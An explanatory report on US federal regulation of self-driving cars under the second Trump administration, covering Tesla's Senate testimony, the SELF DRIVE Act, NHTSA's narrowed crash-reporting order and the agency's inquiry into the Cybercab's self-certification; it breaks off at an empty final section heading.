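# Tesla and federal self-driving car policy under the second Trump administration

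## How does Washington regulate self-driving cars, and what does Tesla want changed?

Federal policy on self-driving cars has changed quickly since Donald Trump began his second term as president in January 2025. The Department of Transportation, under Secretary Sean Duffy, has been rewriting rules that assume a car has a human driver. Tesla, Elon Musk's electric-car company, has more at stake than most companies because it runs a driverless taxi service, Robotaxi, and has designed a two-seat car for it, the Cybercab, with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Federal regulators were still investigating the Cybercab's certification in December 2026. Tesla has pressed for a single national framework. For the first months of Trump's second term, Musk also led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort that removed staff from the agency that regulates Tesla.

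That agency is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the Department of Transportation responsible for vehicle safety.

### Who regulates what

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), binding rules on how brakes, lights, mirrors, seat belts and other parts of a car must perform. Under self-certification, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet every applicable standard, and NHTSA checks afterwards rather than approving cars before they go on sale. The agency can order a recall if it finds a violation, or a safety defect that no standard covers. Its power over defects matters most for self-driving cars, because no federal standard specifies how well software must drive. In May 2026, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi developer, after crashes in Texas in which the cars had trouble changing lanes and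 responding to other vehicles. Some of the evidence came from crash reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order.

Many of the standards assume a driver. The brake standard requires a hand or foot control. Another requires that the driver be able to see which gear the car is in, and two more deal with keeping the windshield clear. Between March and June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping these requirements for cars with no manual controls, according to Covington (2026), a law firm that tracks the agency. Those cars would still have to stop in the same distance as any other car.

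A manufacturer whose design cannot meet a standard may ask for a temporary exemption under Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations. The agency must generally find that the exemption serves the public interest and that the vehicle would be at least as safe as one that complied. An exemption covers no more than 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer per year, which is fewer than Tesla sells on an average day. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in September 2025. In July 2026 NHTSA let it deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years (Fischer 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*). A separate Automated Vehicle Exemption Program covers research and demonstration vehicles, but companies in it may not charge for rides.

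States control most of what happens once a car is on the road. They license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic law and set insurance requirements. Twenty-six states now have statutes on deploying autonomous vehicles, according to *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (Farrah, 2026). Farrah runs the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Zoox, Ford and General Motors but not Tesla. He told senators that many of these laws authorize driverless cars if they obey traffic rules, carry insurance and have a protocol for dealing with police and firefighters. California also requires companies to get permits before they test or deploy the cars.

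Federal law already partly preempts, or displaces, state law on vehicle design. Where a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep its own standard on that aspect only if it is identical to the federal one. Washington has no standard for automated driving, so federal law preempts little in this area, and the states have set their own rules.

Federal and state governments both use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person ready to take over within the places, weather and hours it was designed for, and a Level 5 car would have no such limits. The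 term automated driving system (ADS) applies only to Levels 3 to 5.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which private owners use, is a Level 2 system. Tesla describes Full Self-Driving (Unsupervised), the software for Robotaxi, as Level 4.

### Tesla's case to the Senate

Tesla set out its position at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 4 February 2026. Lars Moravy, its vice president of vehicle engineering, appeared with Farrah; Waymo's chief safety officer; and Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, had already taken a side. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces February 4th Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), blames a "patchwork of state laws and regulations" for slowing the technology down.

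In *Testimony of Lars Moravy*, Moravy (2026) argued that federal standards have not kept up with car technology. Many are decades old, and in Tesla's view they deal poorly with electric drivetrains, automated driving and software that is updated wirelessly after the sale. Moravy warned that if the United States does not lead, other countries will shape the technology and its standards, and China will become the dominant manufacturer of transportation in this century. Moravy proposed that Congress empower the Department of Transportation to create "clear, national standards for autonomy".

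Moravy's model was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), established in 1958, which he said gave American aircraft makers the framework they needed to lead the world. It is an odd precedent for a carmaker because the FAA must certify an aircraft design before anyone may sell it. The FAA also leaves the states almost no say over safety in flight. Applying the same system to cars would bring the uniformity Tesla wants but end self-certification, the feature of American car regulation that lets a manufacturer move fastest. Moravy did not propose federal approval of designs, and the written testimony names no particular standard for repeal.

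In October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election, Musk asked for something closer to the aviation model. He said on Tesla's earnings call that there should be a federal approval process for autonomous vehicles, complained that dealing with fifty states one by one was painful, and offered to help create such a process from a future department of government efficiency. By 2026 Tesla was talking about federal standards instead of approval, but it still wanted a single national policy.

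Moravy's text does not address the points on which that wish faces opposition. It contains no request to preempt state law and does not mention the 2,500-vehicle cap or crash reporting. Six days later, a House panel considered the SELF DRIVE Act, which covers both preemption and crash reporting.

### The crash figures

Moravy's main evidence was a comparison from Tesla's own safety report. Cars with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged travel an average of 5.1 million miles before a major collision, compared with a US average of 699,000. For minor collisions, the figures are 1.5 million and 229,000. The ratios are about 7.3 and 6.6, which Moravy rounded to a "seven-fold improvement", adding that fully autonomous vehicles "will only further these compelling safety statistics".

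That last step does not follow, because the figures describe a Level 2 system and so measure the software and an attentive human together. Crashes that the driver prevents by grabbing the wheel aren't counted, and a driverless car would have nobody to prevent them.

If drivers prevent 86 percent of the major collisions the software would otherwise have, then without them it would crash about seven times as often, or roughly once every 700,000 miles, and would lose its advantage over the US average. Nobody outside Tesla knows the true percentage. It could be far lower, and the software could be excellent. But the testimony includes no count of interventions, and without one, senators cannot use the 5.1 million-mile figure to judge how Robotaxi will perform with no one in the driver's seat.

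Even for supervised driving, Tesla's comparison with the national figure calls for caution. Teslas are newer than the average American car, and many cars in the national figure lack automatic emergency braking. Owners also choose when to switch the system on, and they may well take over in the situations they find hardest. Moravy answered part of this by saying that the system runs in the broadest range of roads and weather of any driver assistance on sale. That doesn't make the two sets of driving comparable, and the testimony has no breakdown by road type or age of car. Tesla has a better reply to the common suspicion that the software might hand back control just before impact so that the crash isn't attributed to it. The company's published method counts a crash against the system if it was active at any point in the five seconds before.

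Moravy also cited the insurer Lemonade, which announced in January 2026 that it would cut its per-mile rate for Teslas by about half while the software is engaged. The discount is more persuasive than a carmaker's own statistics, since an insurer that misjudges the risk loses money, but it covers only miles driven under human supervision.

There is better evidence on driverless cars, but it comes from a competitor, Waymo. Farrah reported that Waymo's cars in San Francisco had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles on surface streets, compared with 8.04 for human drivers in the same city. Waymo's cars covered almost 30 million miles there with only riders aboard. The figures come from Waymo's own trade association, but they compare driverless cars with human drivers on the same city's streets, as a case for Robotaxi would need to do. Farrah also testified that driver assistance is helpful,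 "but it is not autonomous driving."

### The SELF DRIVE Act

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, had introduced bills on self-driving cars in 2017, 2020 and 2021 without success. They brought a new draft to a House hearing in January 2026, and Latta introduced it on 5 February. Five days later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade voted 12 to 11 to forward it to the full committee. Dingell had withdrawn as a sponsor by then and voted no. Smart Cities Dive (2026) and other outlets reported this as a vote of the full committee, but FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracker, records the bill as forwarded by the subcommittee.

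The bill's main requirement is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an automated driving system is safe enough to sell. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) contains the fullest version. This replacement text, which subcommittee chairman Gus Bilirakis offered for the vote, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, define the conditions the system can handle, set out the hazard analysis, and explain how the system detects pedestrians, obeys traffic law and comes to a safe stop. Manufacturers would have to show it to NHTSA on request, but no official would have to read or approve it before the cars went on sale.

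Other terms bear directly on Tesla:

- **Manual controls.** No federal standard could require a steering wheel or pedals in a car designed only for driverless operation, so long as an occupant can order it to stop safely and then get out.
- **Crash data.** Manufacturers would report crashes, and their total automated mileage each quarter, to a new national repository. Once it was running, the Standing General Order would no longer apply to vehicles with an ADS.
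- **Direct sales.** States could go on prohibiting manufacturers from selling cars directly to the public, which is how Tesla sells them. The substitute protects these laws in two separate clauses.

The safety-case requirement doesn't cover Level 2 systems, so Tesla would need a safety case for Robotaxi's software but not for the supervised version in its customers' cars.

The bill would keep the 2,500-vehicle cap. The often-repeated figure of 90,000 comes from a separate draft by Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the full committee, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. The cap would matter less for a car like the Cybercab if the manual-controls clause became law, because its manufacturer would no longer need an exemption from the requirement for manual controls.

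### The dispute over preemption

Under the substitute, a state could not prohibit the sale of an automated vehicle, "in whole or in part", once its manufacturer had developed a safety case. States also could not require manufacturers to report crashes to them. State agencies would instead use the federal repository, and would have to keep confidential any information that NHTSA agrees to withhold as commercially sensitive at a company's request. States would keep their authority over traffic law, registration, insurance and inspections, and injured people could still sue.

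It is hard to say where the sale of a car ends and its operation begins. States would also keep powers over operation that are "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. But a driverless car's operation on the road is largely the performance of its driving system, so it is unclear whether states could require a permit that depends on how well the software handles school buses. Adam Raviv of the law firm Sidley, whose analysis Smart Cities Dive cited, thought the January draft might still allow state rules for vehicles already in use. The uncertainty would probably lead to years of litigation.

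Supporters argue that companies cannot build a national business on fifty sets of rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) makes this case, as did Cruz and the carmakers' main trade group. Their legal point is sound, because the federal government has regulated vehicle design for decades and a state that dictated it would be doing NHTSA's job. Their claim that differing state rules are stifling the industry is weaker. Farrah, who wants a federal law, praised the state statutes, noted how much they have in common, and told senators that deployments had risen steadily without any federal framework.

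The first objection concerns the safety case. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, pointed out at the January hearing that manufacturers would not routinely have to submit it to anyone. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) criticized a "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". The strongest argument against the preemption clause is that it would take effect when a company finished its safety case, whether or not NHTSA had looked at the document. Preemption ordinarily replaces a state rule with an enforceable federal rule that has already gone through public comment. Under this bill, state rules would give way first, and NHTSA would have until September 2027 to issue the standard for safety cases. That standard would require a manufacturer to make a safety argument but would not set a level of performance that the car must reach.

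The National Governors Association raised concerns about the loss of state authority, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*, and labor unions also opposed the bill. Cities have to deal with driverless cars that stop in the wrong place. During a blackout in San Francisco, Waymo cars halted at dark traffic signals and blocked the road. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts cited the episode when she asked for more data on unexpected stoppages. The substitute would not provide that data because its reporting requirement covers crashes, so a car that delayed an ambulance without hitting anything would not have to be reported.

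In a letter of 8 July 2026, which Fischer describes, NHTSA told developers that it had found a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, including by driving into active emergency scenes. The letter set no binding standard. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief then backed a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, that would create one. Local officials will thus accept federal rules that bind the companies, but they resist losing their own powers before such rules exist, so the conflict is not simply between cities and Washington.

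### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Guthrie had hoped to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to the surface transportation bill, which Congress must renew every few years to fund highways and transit. The existing law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In May the House Transportation Committee approved a $580 billion successor, the BUILD America 250 Act, which includes a federal framework for automated trucks and buses. The Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles passenger cars, sent its contribution, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, to the full House on 21 May. Holland & Knight (2026) found no major provisions on automated vehicles in it. According to Covington's summary, the bill would require NHTSA to decide exemption requests within a year.

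In a letter to Congress on 22 July, Duffy asked for a voluntary pilot program "with preemptive authority", an end to restrictive deployment caps, and safety standards suited to driverless vehicles. These requests go further than anything in Moravy's written testimony, and the one on caps also goes further than the SELF DRIVE Act. Duffy also called for mandatory safety management systems, which are formal procedures inside a company for finding and fixing hazards. This is stricter than the House substitute, which would let manufacturers choose whether to describe theirs.

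Congress put off the September deadline on 1 September, when the House cleared a measure extending the existing transportation law to 11 December, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). The highway bill was still not law in mid-November. At the end of that month, Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) relayed Politico's list of priorities for the session's final weeks. The list included defense, farming, college athletics and stock trading by members of Congress, but not self-driving cars. FastDemocracy's record of the SELF DRIVE Act shows no action after the subcommittee vote of 10 February.

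Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will control the House. According to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026), Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the Transportation Committee, has said that he will not start the highway bill from scratch. Its provisions on trucks may therefore survive. A law for passenger cars will need the support of Democrats on Energy and Commerce such as Dingell, who voted against the draft in February but said the same day that she still expected a bipartisan law.

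## What did the 2025 change to crash reporting remove?

NHTSA could change crash reporting without Congress because the Standing General Order is the agency's own. Since 2021 the order has required carmakers and self-driving developers to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. By January 2025 Tesla had filed over 1,600 reports, covering more than four in five of the reported crashes involving driver assistance, according to NPR's *Safety advocates fear Tesla will face less accountability for car crashes under Trump* (2025). Reuters (2024) found that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported up to mid-October 2024.

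In December 2024, Reuters also reported that Trump's transition team wanted to scrap the requirement. The group drafting a 100-day automotive policy strategy had called it a mandate for "excessive" data collection. Reuters could not determine whether Musk had any part in this, and Jason Miller, a Trump adviser, said the recommendations came from outsiders with no role in setting policy. One source told Reuters that Tesla executives had discussed with Musk the need to push for an end to the requirement, and had concluded that they would need a new administration to get it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include most major manufacturers but not Tesla, had also complained that the requirement was burdensome.

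### The order survived, with fewer triggers

The administration did not follow the recommendation. On 24 April 2025, the Department of Transportation announced an Automated Vehicle Framework. Sedgwick (2025), a claims-management company, lists the framework's three principles as prioritizing the safety of automated vehicles already on public roads, removing unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enabling commercial deployment. The first two actions under the framework were to amend the Standing General Order and widen an exemption program for research vehicles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Tesla faces new federal probe into delayed accident reporting*, Duffy said companies had complained that crash reporting was "way too expensive", but he also said the reports helped the department monitor road safety. Fortune reported that the department stressed that only the paperwork would change, not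 the reporting requirement.

That was not quite right, because NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) also narrowed the range of crashes that companies had to report under the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023).

| Event | Second version (from 15 May 2023) | Third version (from 16 June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | Report in one day, update on day ten | Report in five days |
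| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist involved | Report in one day if the person was struck or injured, was riding a damaged vehicle, or allegedly contributed to the crash | Report in five days, only if a vehicle struck the person |
| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away alone, ADS | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away alone, Level 2 | Five days | No report |
| Any other ADS crash | Monthly report | Monthly report if damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if the car crashed alone or struck something |
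| New information about a crash | Update for any material change | Update for nine listed items, and only for crashes on the five-day track |
| Several companies responsible for one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has materially different information |
| Month with nothing to report | Report confirming this | No report |

The 2025 amendment was the first to remove the tow-away trigger for Level 2 cars. NHTSA (2021) described the original order as covering tow-aways for both kinds of system, with a one-day deadline that the agency was about to extend to five days. The first amendment, in August 2021, changed nothing of substance, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and the second version kept the trigger. The removal is easy to miss in the agency's own summary of the 2025 amendment, on the web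 page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, where the only example of a narrower scope is the damage threshold for automated driving systems.

That threshold mostly excludes minor crashes in which somebody else hits the automated car, such as a bump from behind at a red light. A crash in which a driverless car scrapes a parked van must still appear in a monthly report, even if the repair costs $200, because the driverless car hit the van.

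The narrower rule on pedestrians and cyclists has more effect on Level 2 cars. Suppose a supervised Tesla swerves around a pedestrian and hits a parked car, without setting off an airbag or sending anyone to hospital. Under the second version, Tesla had to report the crash within a day of learning that the pedestrian had allegedly contributed to it. Under the third version, Tesla doesn't have to report it, because no vehicle struck the pedestrian.

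### The same crash with and without a driver

If a Tesla on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) hits a concrete barrier and has to be towed away, but no airbag inflates and nobody goes to hospital, Tesla no longer has to report the crash. Before 16 June 2025, it had to report such a crash within five days of learning of it. The monthly reports that cover lesser crashes apply only to automated driving systems, which do not include Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

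If a driverless Tesla hits the same barrier in the same way, the five-day deadline applies before and after the change. Even if the car could drive away, Tesla would have to file a monthly report, since no other vehicle was involved. Having an employee in the car as a safety monitor would not change this, because the order classifies a system by what it is designed to do.

The amendment left reporting on Robotaxi largely intact. It dropped the requirement to report a type of crash involving customers' cars, which account for nearly all of Tesla's reports.

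### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets every month, after removing personal information, including the last six digits of the vehicle identification number and the exact day of the crash. Companies may also claim that three items are confidential business information: the name of the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, a written account of the crash. The second version of the order had much the same three exceptions. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims narrow and to bracket the specific words in the narrative that they want withheld. The text then stays hidden until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim.

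For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every crash narrative in full, while Waymo, Zoox and others let the public read theirs, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 of its Robotaxi narratives. Electrek judged that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault. Two of the crashes happened in Austin while remote operators were driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025 one such operator took over at the safety monitor's request, sped up, and drove over a curb into a metal fence. The narratives let readers distinguish remote operators' mistakes from software mistakes, which call for different remedies.

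The dispute over redaction continued after the release. On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, wrote to NHTSA to ask why it lets Tesla redact all details of its crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They relied on a post from November 2025, so their complaint was already out of date for Robotaxi, though it may still hold for crashes in customers' cars, which are far more numerous. Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organization, argued that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" count as confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law forbids it to release protected information, but that it would keep reviewing what companies mark as confidential.

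Tesla also filed many reports late. In *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), the opening record of an inquiry that began on 19 August 2025, NHTSA said that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of them. Tesla submitted many in a single batch and others gradually. It blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA formally requested more information on 25 September. The looser deadlines of 2025 do not excuse the earlier delays, because the third version of the order expressly leaves previous versions enforceable. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

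### More reports, fewer hours

The number of reports has risen since the amendment. In December 2024, NHTSA said it had received data on more than 2,700 crashes since 2021, counting both kinds of system. It now expects 3,704 initial reports a year on Level 2 crashes and 5,425 on automated driving systems, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026). NHTSA filed that document with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that must approve federal paperwork requirements. NHTSA says the Level 2 estimate is consistent with what it has received under the new rules.

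These numbers don't measure how many crashes the amendment left out, because the technology was spreading at the same time. Level 2 features were in just over a quarter of new vehicles in the 2021 model year, and by 2025 one common form was available in about half, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026).

NHTSA estimates that crash reporting takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous approval. Abolished categories of paperwork account for 5,639 of the hours saved. Part of the remaining reduction comes from better estimates and companies' growing experience rather than from the amendment. At NHTSA's average labor cost of $126 an hour, the full reduction saves about $1.5 million a year. The remaining work costs the industry $2.4 million a year, or some $22,000 for each of about 110 companies. Tesla's cost would be much higher than average, at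 roughly $750,000 if it still files four-fifths of the Level 2 reports.

The Alliance says these figures are far too low, because a company must examine every crash it hears about to learn which ones it has to report. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of 18,000 claims and notices a year under an older reporting program, though not all involved cars with driver assistance. The objection is fair, since NHTSA counts two hours for each report filed and no time for crashes that a company reviews and rules out. But even at ten times the official estimate, the average company would spend about $220,000 a year, which makes "way too expensive" hard to believe for a large carmaker.

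### Why the counts cannot rank companies

Tesla's main complaint about the data is sound. NHTSA does not collect the number of vehicles a company has on the road or the miles they travel, so a company may report more crashes because its vehicles drive more miles in total. If one company has 100 crashes over 500 million miles and another has 20 over 50 million, the first has five times as many crashes but half the crash rate.

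Companies also differ in how much they know about their cars' crashes. Tesla's cars transmit crash data almost at once, while some competitors depend on customers to tell them. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports cites both cases to argue that a company able to monitor its cars should have to find and report their crashes. At present, a company must report a crash only after it receives notice of it.

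None of this proves that Tesla's rate is low. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who later testified alongside Moravy, told Reuters that Tesla probably reports a "far greater proportion" of its incidents than other carmakers. He thought Teslas probably also have more such crashes, because more Teslas have the technology and their drivers use it more often, including in situations it can't handle. Mileage data would help to separate these explanations, and the SELF DRIVE Act would require it for automated driving systems. NHTSA has declined to add it to the order. The agency regards the reports as an early warning of defects and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

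The amendment also limited one way of checking Tesla's own statistics. Markey and Blumenthal, drawing on a Reuters investigation, wrote that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. They pointed out that Tesla could have used federal figures for airbag crashes instead, and the order still requires Tesla to report its airbag crashes. But comparing Teslas with the national towing figures requires knowing how many Teslas were towed after crashing with the software on. The second version of the order required Tesla to report every such case it learned of. The third requires a report only if the crash meets another trigger, such as an airbag deployment.

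### Lost warnings or less clutter?

Supporters of broad reporting point out that, according to NHTSA, the data had influenced nine recalls and ten investigations of six companies by late 2024. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who had advised the agency, told NPR that she "saw crash after crash after crash, predominantly Teslas". The reports helped NHTSA build the case for the 2023 recall of Autopilot, the forerunner of Full Self-Driving. Such patterns emerge from many similar crashes, most of them less serious than the eventual fatal one, so requiring reports of fewer crashes could delay their discovery.

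NHTSA answered its critics in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice published on 26 May. After reviewing thousands of reports, the agency considers reports of minor "fender benders" less likely to be useful and wants its staff to focus on severe crashes. It added in its filing with the budget office that duplicate reports had sometimes caused confusion about whether a crash was new. The one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, although NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days.

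NHTSA has the stronger argument on deadlines, duplicates and empty monthly reports, since removing them loses little information. The threshold for minor crashes carries some risk, because a robotaxi that brakes for no reason may get hit from behind, and if the damage is slight, NHTSA will not receive a report of the software's mistake. The agency concedes that automation can contribute to a crash even when the automated car is stationary, but notes that companies must still report the severe cases.

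Reports of Level 2 tow-aways are harder to dismiss as clutter, because a car that has to be towed usually has more than minor damage. NHTSA says it treats the two systems differently because an automated driving system performs the whole driving task and so warrants closer oversight. That justifies asking for more reports on driverless cars, but it doesn't explain why a tow-away should no longer trigger a report when a driver is supervising the system. A draft bill in the California Legislature (2025) would have companies report these crashes to the state instead, with the information required by the second version of the federal order.

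In May 2026 the Alliance asked NHTSA to go much further by ending Level 2 reporting altogether and shortening the 30-second window to five seconds, the period Tesla uses in its own safety statistics. NHTSA refused both requests, saying that Level 2 reports had informed many investigations and that the longer window allows for confusion while control passes between car and driver.

The third version of the order expires in April 2028, three years after it was issued. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation but had not proposed any text as of the May 2026 notice. The agency said it would reconsider the 30-second window as part of that work and invited research on the question. A formal proposal would let the public comment on which crashes companies must report.

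## Why did Tesla certify the Cybercab itself instead of seeking an exemption?

An exemption would have limited Tesla to 2,500 Cybercabs a year, and the company plans to build far more. It instead certified that the car meets every applicable federal standard, even though the standards call for a brake pedal and mirrors, which the Cybercab lacks. Tesla has not published its legal reasoning. It certified the car just as NHTSA was making exemptions easier to get.

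### Exemptions became easier to get

NHTSA can exempt research and demonstration vehicles, a power it historically used for imports. From 2016 through 2024 it exempted 347 imported automated vehicles, according to its letter to Zoox (NHTSA, 2025). On 24 April 2025 the agency's chief counsel opened the Automated Vehicle Exemption Program to US-built vehicles. The statute doesn't mention where a vehicle comes from, so NHTSA could do this without writing a new regulation.

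Zoox received a demonstration exemption with 28 conditions on 4 August 2025. It could not charge fares or drive in heavy rain, and at first it could run no more than 50 cars at a time. A remote assistant had to be ready to stop any car. Zoox had one business day to report a crash and five to report a car that got stuck in a travel lane for more than two minutes.

A company that wants to charge for rides needs a Part 555 exemption, and in June 2025 NHTSA promised to decide those applications faster. According to Wccftech's *Tesla Shares Rise By 4% After NHTSA Letter*, the agency admitted that the process was "designed for traditional vehicles" and that applications for automated vehicles tended to need extensive follow-up. As the headline suggests, investors hoped the change would bring approval of the Cybercab within months.

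Zoox, unlike Tesla, used the faster exemption process. At the end of July 2026, it won the first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls (Claims Journal, 2026). The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors, lights and windshield wipers. As a condition, NHTSA (2026) requires Zoox to operate under "Operational Authorizations", which the agency may update and expand as the technology matures. This gives NHTSA influence over how the service grows that it would not have if the manufacturer had validly certified the car.

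NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes the larger package that included the exemption. The agency updated its guidance for applicants and issued an interim rule that makes vehicles eligible even if their manufacturer built them before receiving an exemption. It also put $5 million into a three-year project to help develop the first performance standards for automated driving.

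### Why 2,500 cars a year did not suit Tesla

Tesla says its Texas plant can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, fifty times the exemption cap of 2,500. Musk's strategy depends on building millions of Cybercabs, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), and building one million would take 400 years under the cap. NHTSA estimated that about 1,000 Cybercabs already existed when the service began, or 40 percent of one year's allowance.

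The conditions of an exemption would also have been awkward for Tesla because it plans to sell Cybercabs. It aims to deliver the first ones to customers by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). Zoox owns and operates all its cars, so it can change how the whole fleet runs whenever NHTSA requires it. Tesla would find that harder with cars it had sold.

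Tesla also could not easily have used an exemption for its first 2,500 cars and certified the rest. When Zoox received its demonstration exemption, NHTSA made Zoox remove or cover up any statement that its cars complied with all the standards. After using up its allowance, Tesla would have had to explain why identical cars now complied.

*Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026), an article on the Tesla fan site Tesla North, gave a simpler explanation in April: Tesla had engineered the car to comply with "updated" federal standards. But NHTSA didn't propose its update to the brake standard until June, and a proposal does not change the law.

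### From the Austin launch to a one-sentence reply

Tesla began offering paid rides in Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk sent dozens of the cars onto the streets and held a launch event. NHTSA opened audit query AQ26002 that same day to examine Tesla's basis for certifying the car. The opening record, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), states that the vehicles lack "permanently attached" manual controls and that Tesla plans to expand to more vehicles and places. The agency announced the inquiry the next day, and Tesla's shares fell nearly 6 percent.

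On 10 September NHTSA followed up with 21 legally binding requests for information in its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026). It asked which standards Tesla considered applicable, how Tesla had established that the car met each one, and whether Tesla had any evidence to the contrary, including from tests it had dismissed as invalid. A Tesla officer had to swear that the answers were complete and correct.

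If Tesla fails to respond to the order fully or truthfully, it faces the same maximum penalties as for late crash reports. The widely reported $139 million is therefore the maximum fine for failing to respond properly, not for certifying the car wrongly. Anyone who falsifies or withholds information could face up to 15 years in prison.

NHTSA originally asked for the answers by 30 September. Tesla requested eight more weeks and got until 30 October, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). The public version of Tesla's response is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

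Some of the file, such as engineering data and expansion plans, may well deserve protection. Treating Tesla's reading of a public regulation as a trade secret seems harder to justify. Zoox also claimed confidentiality for the attachments to its request for a demonstration exemption, but the request letter, which briefly defends the company's legal position, is public.

NHTSA had announced no finding by early December. It is separately considering a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones.

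### Can a rule for human drivers apply to a car without one?

Federal law forbids a company to sell a car unless the car complies with all "applicable" standards. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla's defense to depend on that word. NHTSA evidently does too, since its tenth request told Tesla to list any passenger-car requirement it considers inapplicable, including because the rule was written without self-driving cars in mind.

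The argument has some appeal because regulators wrote these rules to help a driver see, steer and stop, and a Cybercab has no human driver. The argument's strength depends on the wording of each standard.

FMVSS 135 provides that "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." This is the hardest requirement for Tesla to get around, because it specifies equipment the Cybercab doesn't have. Tesla could argue that the purpose is to make the car stop on command, and that software can do this without a pedal. But companies make that argument when they seek an exemption, and they must then show that their design is at least as safe overall. If a manufacturer could make that judgment alone, it would rarely need an exemption, and the cap on exempt vehicles would have little effect.

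FMVSS 111 covers rear visibility, and NHTSA asked whether the Cybercab has inside and outside mirrors and a rearview image. Tesla's argument is somewhat better here, since a mirror is useless without a driver to look in it. But the standard requires passenger cars to have mirrors, and the Cybercab is a passenger car, so the requirement binds Tesla even if the mirrors would serve no purpose.

**Turn signals.** FMVSS 108 requires the signal to cancel when the steering wheel is turned back, and requires that the driver also be able to cancel it by hand. Tesla could argue that this rule governs how a driver's signal control behaves, so it doesn't apply to a car without one. This is probably the best of its three arguments. But Tesla certified the car under every applicable standard, so its argument about brakes would also have to succeed.

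Tesla may instead be relying on removable controls. NHTSA asked whether a person can drive the Cybercab with temporarily attached equipment, and whether Tesla counted that equipment toward compliance. This could explain how Tesla certified a car with no pedal under a standard that requires one. But federal law forbids manufacturers to disable safety equipment installed to meet a standard, and NHTSA asked Tesla to explain how removing the controls was consistent with that rule.

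### What NHTSA has said before

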